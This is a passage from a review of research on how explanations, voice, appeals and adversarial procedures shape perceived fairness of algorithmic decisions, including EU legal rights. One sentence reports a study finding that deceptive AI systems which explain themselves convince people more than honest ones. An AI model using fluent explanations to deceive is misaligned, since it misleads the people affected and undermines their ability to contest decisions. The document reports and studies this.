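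In the second experiment, which was online, 325 participants each saw 12 cases, with either a single style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Style now made little difference. It affected ratings of how fair the process was only for loans, and it had some effect on whether people thought the factors were appropriate. In the third experiment, 65 people saw one applicant turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained the decision in a different style. With the styles side by side, people did rate them differently. They rated the similar-case explanation lowest, most consistently in comparison with the counterfactual one.

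Binns and colleagues suggest that people who keep seeing one explanation style get used to it and focus on the facts of the case instead. They also point out that every style described the same inputs, so people's firm opinions about those inputs could have mattered more than the presentation. A refused borrower normally gets one explanation from one lender, so his situation is closer to the second experiment than the third, and the choice of style may matter less to him than designers suppose. But the main statistical tests compared the styles with one another, so they provide little evidence on whether an explanation is better than none.

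### Reasons in a refusal letter

A larger German experiment does compare decisions given with and without reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people letters in which public services refused an asylum seeker's request to move to a centre near his sister, a mother's request for a bilingual daycare place, and a student's application to a master's programme. Half the participants read letters signed by a human official, and half read letters stating that the decision was fully automated. The letters gave no reason or one of four kinds of reason. Participants rated the fairness of the decision and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

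| Kind of reason | Wording in the daycare letter, in short | Gain over no reason, human decision | Gain over no reason, automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The office follows the applicable regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on capacity at the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | The rule, and: you could have had a place if you had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
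| Causal | The rule, and: the centres you chose have no free place | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the individual case raised ratings most, and by far more than the 0.3 points that intelligible reasoning added in Chen and colleagues' court stories. They also raised ratings of the machine's decision more than the human's. The human decision scored more than 0.47 points higher than the machine's when people got no reason, an empty one or a general rule, but only about 0.2 points higher when they got a causal or counterfactual reason.

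Causal and counterfactual explanations did equally well overall, but the causal explanation did better in the daycare case. The mother had asked for a place within walking distance, and the counterfactual explanation implied that she could have had a place if she had dropped that requirement. A counterfactual probably works better when it suggests a change that the person could reasonably make. Participants in Binns and colleagues' first experiment thought an outcome was undeserved when the suggested change was unrealistic.

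The gain in fairness ratings may support the relational account, since giving a reason in a letter doesn't change the decision. But people may also have rated the letter as fairer because learning that the centres were full reassured them that the refusal was correct. The fairness score can't separate these explanations, because ratings of the decision and of the treatment were so strongly correlated (0.88). The participants were also observers, and they rated fairness, not whether the office had the right to decide this way.

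In hiring, explanations seem mainly to improve how people feel the organisation has treated them. In *Perceived algorithmic fairness* (Ochmann, Michels and colleagues, 2024), 801 people went through an online application for paid work in market studies. Information about the algorithm and a more human-like presentation mainly affected how respectfully treated and how well informed applicants felt, and had weaker effects on their views of the procedure and the result.

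### Living under a score

Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2023), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Legitimacy of Social Scoring Systems*, put people under a scoring system and asked them directly about its legitimacy. Their 148 participants, mostly students in Munich, played a trust game for money in groups of four. In each round, one player chose how much of 10 units to send to another, the experimenters doubled that amount, and the receiver decided how much to return. The rules defined fairness as equal payoffs, so a receiver who got 20 units on top of an initial 10 should return 15.

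In one version, receivers started with 1,000 points and a grade of A, and lost points whenever they returned too little. They could see their points and the point range for each grade. In a second, they saw only their grade. A third showed no score, only reminders to play fair. Grades mattered because senders could look them up before deciding whom to trust and with how much.

People who could see how the score worked rated the system's legitimacy at 3.78 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for people who saw only their grade. This is weak evidence of a gain, because the difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test. The transparent sessions also happened to be shorter and paid less, about €12 compared with €17.

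The bigger difference was in what legitimacy depended on. When participants saw only a grade, those who had liked the experience and their treatment by other players more thought the procedure much fairer (a standardised weight of 0.81), and those who thought it fairer found the system more legitimate. When the scoring was visible, the link between experience and fairness fell to 0.19 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Knowing how the score worked may have given people something other than their own experience to judge the system by. The measure of experience did not include the grade they received, however, and the estimates are imprecise because each version had only about 50 people.

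Loefflad and colleagues' figures don show that people felt more controlled when they could see how they were scored. The average rating was 2.90 with the scoring visible and 2.74 with it hidden, a difference well within chance. Their abstract nevertheless says that transparency increased subjective privacy harm, which they measured by asking how controlled people felt. When the scoring was visible, people who felt more controlled liked the experience less and said they would return less money in a future game. The researchers found neither link when the scoring was hidden. An organisation that publishes how it scores people may therefore lose the cooperation of those who dislike being watched, even if publishing doesn't increase the number of people who feel that way.

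### Transparency for platform workers

More recent work on algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors and pays for work, casts doubt on the value of publication. In *Transparency Fallacy* (2025), 234 people who do paid online tasks tried a mock platform that supposedly used an algorithm to pick suitable tasks for them. One group read a pop-up about how the algorithm matched and monitored workers, a second saw how long each task would take and how many points it earned, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

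Workers who read the pop-up rated informational fairness at 3.19 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.17 from those who got no information. People in a preliminary study had rated the version of the platform with the pop-up as more transparent, so the pop-up was not too subtle to notice. Seeing time and points together raised ratings of how fairly the platform distributed rewards from 3.48 to 3.85. Neither kind of information reliably changed ratings of overall fairness.

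The researchers suggest that information about an algorithm prompts workers to question it, which cancels out the benefit. They may be right, but they didn't measure questioning, and a simpler explanation is that the workers had no grievance. The platform offered everyone the same tasks and refused nobody, and many workers said they had no reason to think the allocation unfair. Henning and Langenbach's participants, by contrast, were reading about people who had just lost something they wanted. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calls explanations a key mechanism for perceived fairness. The evidence for this is much better when explanations give reasons for a refusal than when they describe a system in general terms.

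### Explanations that lower acceptance

An explanation can make people less willing to accept a decision if it reveals a factor they think should not have been used. A borrower who assumed that the bank had looked at sensible things might have accepted a refusal until he read that his postcode had counted 3 points against him. In Binns and colleagues' first experiment, one participant protested that people don't choose their gender or where they are born. People may also object to the weight of a factor they accept as relevant. Another participant agreed that existing debts mattered to a loan decision but thought that 7 points against the applicant was out of proportion.

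*Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) hypothesizes that people judge a system's fairness mainly against their own understanding of which features it relies on and how it reaches decisions. If so, an explanation can raise or lower acceptance, depending on whether the real features are better or worse than people had imagined.

In Henning and Langenbach's university case, when a human had signed the refusal, stating the general admission rule earned a lower fairness rating than only referring to the applicable regulations, perhaps because the rule gave readers something to disagree with. This happened only in the university case and only for the human decision. In the daycare case, stating the rule earned a higher rating than referring to the regulations.

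An explanation can lower acceptance without being faulty. If the bank shouldn't be using postcodes, the borrower's anger is justified, and the decision was less legitimate in the normative sense than he had believed. The counterfactual explanation would have avoided this anger by telling him only about his income and the size of the loan. A bank that picks whichever explanation produces the fewest complaints will tend to pick explanations like that one.

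### Explanations with no content

Psychologists call a reason that gives no information "placebic". The term comes from a 1978 paper by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. In their experiment, researchers asked to jump the queue at a photocopier. People agreed far more often if the request included a reason, even if it was only that the researcher had to make copies. The effect disappeared when the favour was large. Valerie Folkes published a partial replication in 1985.

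The reference to "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings even for refusals that mattered a good deal to the applicants, which seems to contradict the suggestion that empty reasons fail when the stakes are high. But the participants weren't the applicants, so the refusals didn't affect them. The phrase also has some content, because it implies that the office followed rules and didn't decide on a whim. People who care about neutrality could reasonably give it some credit, although any office could print the same sentence whether or not it was true.

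Experiments testing empty explanations with AI systems have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes one in which empty explanations for healthy recommendations changed trust as much as real ones did, and another in which they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. Two other experiments found an effect only for humans. In one, empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. In the other, they made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. Henning and Langenbach also found a slightly larger gain from the empty reason for human decisions, but the difference was not significant.

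According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), deceptive systems that explained themselves convinced people more than honest systems did. Language models can now write a fluent justification for almost any decision, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes such narratives as "trust heuristics rather than decision aids". *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) warns that easy explanations today could lead people to demand fewer later.

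Ratings of fairness or trust can't distinguish a good explanation from a merely soothing one. A better test is to have people use the explanation. In earlier chess research that *Beyond Satisfaction* builds on, players who got usable explanations from an AI assistant later did significantly better on test puzzles than players who got empty ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that, to detect misplaced trust, participants must be unable to check the answer themselves and the AI must be wrong often enough for blind trust to hurt their performance. None of the fairness experiments above tested whether an explanation helped anyone spot a bad decision.

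### Explanations as material for a challenge

For the person subject to a decision, the test of an explanation is whether it helps them contest the decision. Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argue that researchers have wrongly treated explanations as ends in themselves. People who receive an explanation still have no voice unless they can object to the decision, and without the explanation they would have little basis for objecting.

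Suppose the borrower never missed a payment and the bank confused him with someone else. He would see the mistake in the list of weights, which includes a missed payment, but not in the counterfactual, which might even lead him to borrow less because of another man's record. On this view, the counterfactual's good ratings are irrelevant.

Yurrita and colleagues also want explanations to cover choices that the organisation made before anyone applied. The borrower might dispute the bank's decision to learn from past customers' records if few of those customers lived or worked as he does. He would need to know why the bank chose those records and what harm it expected from leaving others out. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are difficult to produce. Organisations would have to record their reasons at the time, settle which choices are open to challenge, and put the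 answers in terms that a borrower or his lawyer could use. Yurrita and colleagues propose these explanations but haven't tested whether people would find them fairer.

Their argument is more convincing about what explanations should do than about why people like them. Henning and Langenbach's participants gave credit even to a reason that nobody could use in an appeal. Wang and colleagues' average for explanations combines systems with and without an appeal, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation alone. The argument still matters to designers of these procedures, because the explanation that people accept most readily may be the least useful for challenging a decision.

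### The legal right to an explanation

European law also links explanation to challenge. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. As the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score already counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder for a lender to avoid both rights by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself.

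A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In the resulting case, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), better known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the CJEU ruled on what information the customer was owed. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision.

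A company doesn't satisfy the right to reasons just by handing over or publishing its algorithm. The court said it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual). But a counterfactual that mentions only a borrower's income would hardly tell him which data his bank used. If a company claims an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

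Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most uses that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the right applies even when a human takes part in the decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

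It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed parts of the Act because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were late. The Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms. The amended *Article 113* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed sections. A company could therefore argue that none of its systems count as high-risk until December 2027, and that it does not have to provide explanations before then.

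The literal reading also has the odd result that a rejected job applicant might have the right to ask what part software played in the decision before the Act requires anyone to tell her that software was involved. Article 26(11), which requires notifying people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them, is in one of the postponed sections, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) records a grace period for it. For now, her safer claim is under the GDPR, provided that the software effectively made the decision.

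## Hearings and appeals

A borrower who finds someone else's missed payment in the bank's explanation still needs a way to tell the bank. There are four ways to do this, though many organisations offer only one or two.

| Route | What he submits | Who reads it | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement before the decision | His account of his circumstances, such as a new job | Whoever or whatever makes the decision | The original decision |
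| New information after the decision | Proof that the missed payment isn't his | Often the same system or official that refused him | The refusal, on a corrected file |
| Second decision by a different person | Only a request | Someone who took no part in the refusal | The refusal, on the same file |
| A say in the rules | An objection to the use of postcodes | The people who design or run the system | Future decisions, though perhaps not his own |

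Review by a second reader and submitting more documents suit different complaints. If a person's file contains a mistake, a second reader who sees only that file will probably repeat it. If the file is correct but the software assessed it too harshly, sending more documents to the same software may achieve nothing.

Researchers discuss all four as contestability, a term they also use for other ideas. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes "recourse", which some computer scientists define as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing the inputs. In a loan decision, recourse in this sense treats the bank as right and leaves the borrower to earn more, whereas an appeal allows that the bank may have been wrong. Another version, "contestability by design", would involve a sample of the affected people in designing the system, so that fewer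 of them have reason to complain later.

Lyons and colleagues also analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The submissions differed on what contestability is, but generally treated it as a protection for individuals that needs the same processes as a challenge to a human decision. Using the same processes may be too simple an approach. An article in Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, raises the question of what grounds anyone has to contest a decision if the algorithm did exactly what its programmers intended. People often accuse an official of misapplying a rule. Software seldom misapplies its rules, so a complaint about it is more likely to concern the data or the rule itself.

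### Voice before a decision

The psychologist Robert Folger brought the term "voice" into this research in *Distributive and procedural justice* (1977). In his experiment, participants worked for pay that someone else divided unfairly, and some could tell that person what division they thought was fair. Having this voice reduced their sense of injustice. But Folger also varied whether the pay improved over time, and someone who asks for more and then gets more has good reason to think that speaking worked.

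Giving people a voice can also backfire. Folger and three colleagues reported in 1979 that participants who still got an unfair share, and then learned that a peer also thought it unfair, could become more resentful if they had been given a voice than if they had not. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting*, De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) studied "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to consider. Employees who suspected their managers of this spoke up less, and their teams had more conflict.

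These findings seem to contradict the experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which people benefited from speaking even when it was too late to change anything. But those participants spoke once, in a laboratory, and had no history of failed requests. An employee can see the same request fail every year and compare experiences with colleagues. A company that adds a comment box to its application form but has software ignore the comments may face no objections until applicants find out.

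Voice also seems to make decisions feel fairer when a computer makes them. *Let the user have a say* (Hellwig, Buchholz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 138 people monitored temperature scales while a system decided how many scales each would have to watch in a final round. Participants who could state their preference rated the system as fairer. Higher fairness ratings went with more trust in the system and greater job satisfaction.

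*Control! Why employees should have a voice in automated decision-making* (Hellwig, Schmid-Palzer and Maier, 2025) reports two studies of 108 people each, who read about a decision made at work by a human or a computer. Having a voice increased trust and satisfaction in both cases. Perceived control accounted statistically for the effect, which suggests that participants thought speaking gave them some influence. This fits poorly with both accounts of why procedure matters, that it corrects mistakes and that it shows respect. Someone who asks to watch fewer scales isn't correcting a mistake and may just want less work, and the studies give no particular sign that she is looking for respect.

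### An experiment on a rejected loan

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed test of appeals alongside other procedures. They recruited 279 people online and kept the 267 who passed attention checks. Each person read about Kim, who applied to a bank for a loan. The bank asked for ten pieces of information, including income, credit score, education and number of dependents, and rejected the application a few hours later.

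The researchers varied four features of the story:

- Stakes: Kim wanted the money for a house or for a holiday.
- Explanation: participants saw only what information the bank had asked for, or they also learned how much each item had counted and what would have got the loan approved.
- Human oversight: the process was fully automated, or a bank employee checked decisions about which the algorithm had low confidence.
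- Contestability: Kim could not challenge a rejection, could object and add information, or could ask a different person for a new decision.

In the versions where Kim could add information, the same system reconsidered the application, together with the same employee if one had been involved. In the versions with a new decision, the human reviewer had only the information Kim had already given. The experiment therefore separates two routes that real appeals often combine. The story had 24 versions, from two options for each of three features and three options for contestability, and about 11 people read each version.

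Participants rated fairness from −3 to 3. Yurrita and colleagues report effect sizes as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a feature accounts for after setting aside the other features' effects. Explanations had a large effect on ratings of informational fairness (0.22), and the option to appeal had a large effect on ratings of procedural fairness (0.14). The effect of the option to appeal didn't detectably depend on whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee oversaw the algorithm or what the loan was for.

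Human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness, and a Bayesian analysis found the data about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. But the employee looked only at doubtful cases, so participants may have assumed that no one had looked at Kim's. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study highly valued a form of human involvement that went much further, in which a person made the final choice.

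The effect of contestability is less impressive when the procedural fairness score is broken into its seven items. By far the largest change was in whether participants thought the outcome could be corrected, where the partial eta squared was 0.46. As Yurrita and colleagues say, this is unsurprising, since the item is about having an appeal process. For whether Kim could express views, the figure was only 0.10. Participants still gave negative ratings on average for both voice and influence when Kim had an appeal:

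| What Kim could do after the rejection | Average rating of voice | Average rating of influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Object and add information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| Ask a different person for a new decision | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants rated Kim's voice about as highly when Kim could only ask for a new decision as when Kim could object and add information. They may have assumed that any appeal to a person includes a conversation, or they may have responded to the general idea of an appeal without thinking much about how this one worked. In either case, their ratings are a poor measure of how much Kim could say.

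The two routes also did equally well on overall procedural fairness. They differed only on whether the process was ethical, where participants favoured the new decision by a person. Yurrita and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is only suggestive.

The experiment doesn't directly show that an appeal makes a refusal seem fairer overall, because the planned tests did not cover that effect. People who rated the procedure as fairer also rated the whole process as fairer, and this link was stronger than the one for informational fairness. But someone who already approved of the bank may have given high marks on every question. Participants were also judging a refusal given to a fictional applicant, not to themselves. Yurrita and colleagues chose this design to limit the influence of getting or not getting what one wants.

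Participants' comments suggest that the appeals lacked human contact. Whether or not an employee oversaw the algorithm, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and 47 wanted applicants to be able to discuss their case with a person. But 47 said the process was quick because it left humans out, and 44 commented on the standardised process, which treats everyone alike. Letting applicants talk to a sympathetic bank employee would make the process somewhat slower and less uniform.

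### What people want from a review

In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) used a conjoint experiment to vary who conducted a review, whether the person affected could take part and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to participate and a quick result. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest.

People's reasons for thinking a review fair covered nearly every motive that researchers have proposed. They wanted the best chance of a favourable result, a full and accurate understanding of their situation, a human reviewer, and to be treated with some dignity. The wish for a favourable result may explain much of the preference for human reviewers.

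Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, proposed that people want control over a decision to improve their chances, and that they prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence than software. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them influence her and helped ensure that she understood.

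Influence and understanding are hard to separate in practice. A borrower who explains that a missed payment was someone else's is influencing the reviewer legitimately. But a reviewer who is swayed by how well someone speaks treats applicants inconsistently, which gives less articulate applicants reason to object. People who prefer human review therefore do not necessarily prefer a fairer procedure.

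### Appeals that did not help

The main evidence against appeals comes from content moderation, in which platforms remove posts or suspend accounts that break their rules. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of them made users see the decision-making as more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control.

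This doesn't contradict the finding that people prefer some kinds of review to others. A user can prefer a human reviewer to an automated one and still think neither makes the moderation fair. Yurrita and colleagues similarly distinguish rating types of appeal from rating a decision process that offers one. Their result is harder to reconcile with the content moderation experiment, because they also compared having an appeal with having none and found a large gain.

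Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. The gain in the loan experiment was largest on an item that came close to measuring whether an appeal exists, while ratings of influence over the outcome rose by less than half a point on a scale from −3 to 3. If Yurrita and colleagues had measured only general fairness and control, they might have found a much smaller gain. Their comparison group may also have exaggerated the gain, because they told those participants that Kim could not contest a rejection due to time constraints. A bank that says it is too busy to hear objections may seem less fair than one that never mentions them.

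The appeals in the loan experiment may also have matched people's complaints better than those in the content moderation experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues found that users' appeals objected not only to the particular decision but also to the goal of moderating content, to automation and to the inconsistency of the whole system. Reversing one decision doesn't address these wider objections. In a preliminary study for the loan experiment, 28 of 58 people said they would contest the factors or their weights, and 10 would contest the use of AI. Yurrita and colleagues designed their two appeals partly in response. One let Kim object to the initial decision, and the other took the AI out of Kim's case by having a person decide afresh. But nothing in the story suggested that either appeal would change how the bank treated other applicants.

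Writing an appeal may make its limits more obvious. Participants in the loan experiment only read that Kim could appeal, so they could imagine the appeal going well. But a user who wants to object to a platform's rules may notice that the form only accepts objections to a single removal. Neither experiment tested this. Together, the two results suggest that an appeal makes people agree that mistakes can be corrected, but doesn't reliably make them feel heard or in control.

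### Changing the rules

Facebook's old "real name" policy shows why users might want more than individual appeals. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) recounts how the company's algorithms systematically suspended the accounts of Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes. Many appealed. Lance Brown Eyes got his name back, but the software did not change, and others with similar names remained at risk. The community eventually used the press to persuade Facebook to change the process.

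Each successful appeal in that case corrected a mistake but left its cause in place. People who value appeals because they correct errors should value a say in the rules even more, since one rule change could prevent thousands of wrongful suspensions. On the relational account, it matters more whether the company treats users as people whose views on the rules count.

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held nine workshops with 33 people from three affected groups (people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists) and asked what they would design instead. Participants mainly suggested representing users like themselves, improving communication and treating people with more compassion. The workshops were small and meant to produce ideas, so they don't show whether these changes would make a platform's decisions more acceptable.

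A say in the rules is of limited use to someone who has just lost an account. Consultation takes months, the platform may adopt someone else's suggestion, and the new rule may not apply to old cases. Each person's influence also shrinks as the platform consults more people.

### Letting people adjust the result

Groups can get much more direct control when an algorithm divides things among them. Lee, Jain and colleagues tested this with 71 people in 23 groups in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). Each group used Spliddit, a website that divides goods according to mathematical definitions of fairness, such as envy-freeness, which means nobody would rather have another person's share.

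The researchers added three features to the website. Explaining the fairness properties that the algorithm guarantees did not by itself make the allocation seem fairer. Showing how each person's inputs led to the allocation made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Letting the group discuss the allocation and change it together made it seem fairer to everyone.

Lee and colleagues call the ability to appeal or modify a result "outcome control", a term they base on the older "decision control". Their participants had far more outcome control than the borrower would have in an appeal, since he can ask for a different result but can't impose one. Participants could also move goods to suit circumstances that the algorithm didn't account for, so the final allocation may have been better. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain partly to this. They also think that making changes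 helped people see that no division could satisfy everyone, and that it brought a human element into the final decision.

The result is therefore good evidence that people like being able to change an allocation, but it can't show that they like it for reasons other than getting a better one. The method would also be hard to apply to loans or jobs. A small group dividing goods can negotiate because everyone affected can take part. Forty applicants for one job can't all adjust the result, and if only the rejected ones could, they would be taking the job from the person who was hired.

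### Appeal rights in European law

European law gives people several of these routes, depending on who made the decision. When Article 22 of the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the organisation must let the person get human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. According to Lyons and colleagues, guidance suggests that this means an internal review but doesn't specify how to carry it out. A bank could apparently use something like either of Kim's two appeals, although the right to human intervention makes it hard to justify having the software alone assess new information.

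The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to give users at least six months to complain free of charge about decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A user can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. This usually costs the user little or nothing, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

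According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. This rate can't be generalised to all moderation decisions, because people with strong cases are more likely to pursue a dispute this far, and the disputes reviewed are a tiny fraction of the millions of decisions that platforms make. It does show that outside reviewers found many mistakes, or at least debatable judgements, in the platforms' decisions. It doesn't measure whether the users who won or lost came to see the platforms as more legitimate.

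People who work through platforms such as delivery apps have separate rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024. A worker can ask for an explanation of a decision an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a human contact. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or withholding pay, the platform must give written reasons. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, and change the system if necessary. One worker's complaint can therefore lead to a change in the rules for everyone, which goes further than an ordinary appeal. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too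 early for meaningful figures on how workers use it.

### Who manages to appeal

TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for people who work in content moderation, says an appeals process can correct errors, let users be heard and show the platform how well users understand its policies. All of this depends on users appealing. Whether they appeal matters even more under a proposal in *How AI Can Learn From the Law* that human experts should review algorithmic decisions only on appeal. This would save a great deal of human effort, because algorithms make so many decisions, but no human would review the decisions that people don't appeal.

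Many people don't appeal, and those who try may not get a review. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users who had experienced content moderation, 230 of whom had appealed. Many of the 230 found no instructions on how to begin, or sent a request and never heard back, and some platforms offered no review. In the United States, the AI Now Institute found state governments using algorithms without telling people that an algorithm had made a decision, or without explaining how to appeal. People could still sue in such cases, but suing takes money, time and some knowledge of one's rights.

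More recent evidence suggests that the large platforms have not solved these problems. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) studied users, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, who had tried to recover lost content or accounts through automated appeals. It found loopholes in those appeals that leave room for discrimination. People in these groups may need appeals more than most users do, because platforms' rules on nudity and sexual content directly affect their work. If appeals fail them, a platform's overall reversal rate could still look acceptable while the people with the strongest complaints give up.

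## Adversarial review

In an ordinary appeal, the borrower makes his own case to someone who usually works for the bank. In an adversarial review, two sides with opposite aims argue before a third party. For his loan, it would have four steps:

1. One advocate argues for granting the loan and another argues for refusing it.
2. Each advocate looks for evidence that helps their own side and chooses what to present. The borrower's advocate might prove that the missed payment belongs to someone else, while the bank's might stress his other debts.
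3. Each attacks the other's case, for example by questioning a witness or pointing out a gap in the figures.
4. The third party, who has done no investigating, decides on the basis of what the two sides presented.

In an inquisitorial procedure, the person who decides also investigates. LaTour and colleagues describe West German civil cases in the 1970s, in which the judge set the order of the evidence, chose expert witnesses from an official list, asked most of the questions and had a duty to find the objective truth. A bank employee who opens the borrower's file, phones the credit agency and makes a new decision does something similar. Most appeals against software decisions are probably closer to this than to a trial with two sides.

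### Mock trials

Thibaut and Walker compared adversarial and inquisitorial trials in experiments with students. In one that Diamond and Zeisel describe, participants faced a charge of business espionage in a made-up case. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and told the rest nothing either way. Each participant then went through one of the two kinds of trial and was found guilty or not guilty. Both the defendants and the observers favoured the adversarial trial. The researchers varied the verdict separately from the procedure, so a higher acquittal rate can't explain this preference.

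*Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* (1980) reports a similar experiment with 111 male students, all facing a charge they knew to be false. They rated the adversarial trial as fairer than the alternative, and its verdict as fairer, more satisfying, less biased and more accurate. But the researchers chose the verdicts, and neither kind of trial got more answers right. Participants may have thought the verdict more accurate because they found the procedure fairer, which may also have happened in Chen and colleagues' study of human and robot judges.

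LaTour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, looked separately at how people felt about guilty verdicts. The 99 defendants, again male students who thought they were innocent, each went through one of four procedures: a single investigator, two investigators, two lawyers with one assigned to represent the defendant, or two lawyers with the defendant choosing the one to represent him. Only the adversarial procedure with a chosen lawyer made defendants significantly more satisfied than a single investigator did, both with the procedure and with a guilty verdict. With about 25 defendants per procedure, the experiment could easily have missed smaller gains from the other versions. Defendants also rated both the procedure and the verdict more favourably when they won.

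People may prefer the adversarial procedure partly because it is more accurate. In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, participants judged a case from 50 statements, half suggesting that an action was lawful and half that it was unlawful. Some had first read a series of cases in which the action was mostly unlawful. This made them more inclined to find the defendant guilty, but it had less effect when two opposing presenters gave the evidence than when one person gave all of it. But advocates whose reward depended on winning presented the facts with more bias than advocates whose reward depended on helping the judge. An adversarial procedure may therefore protect a defendant from a prejudiced judge while giving the judge more slanted evidence. These experiments can't show whether defendants who prefer it want that protection or want someone on their side.

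Diamond and Zeisel object that some of the inquisitorial trials were parodies of real ones. They point out that opposing lawyers in European courts suggest most of the evidence and can ask further questions after the judge has finished. Students who rejected the laboratory version may have been rejecting a procedure that no court uses. This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about French or German justice, but it is weaker for software decisions. A borrower whose bank reviews its own refusal of a loan may have no advocate and no chance to question anyone, much like a defendant in the laboratory's inquisitorial trial.

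### Preferences in other countries

Lind and three colleagues tested whether American students prefer adversarial trials simply because they grew up with them. In *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* (1978), 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany took the role of plaintiff or defendant and rated four procedures. They generally preferred the more adversarial ones, even in countries whose courts work differently.

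The national difference was clearer when students had more options. LaTour and colleagues gave 128 students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and 128 in Hamburg an assault case in which ten pieces of evidence favoured one side and four favoured the other. Half the students at each site rated how much they would like to use each of the twelve procedures. The Americans liked the adversary hearing best, while the Germans preferred mediation with a representative for each side, which leaves the decision to the disputants. But both groups preferred the adversary hearing to the other procedures in which a third party decides.

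In *Procedural Justice and Culture* (1986), American students preferred an adversarial procedure, while Hong Kong students were indifferent. The results suggested that the Hong Kong students may have liked the control the adversarial procedure gave them over the process but disliked the confrontation.

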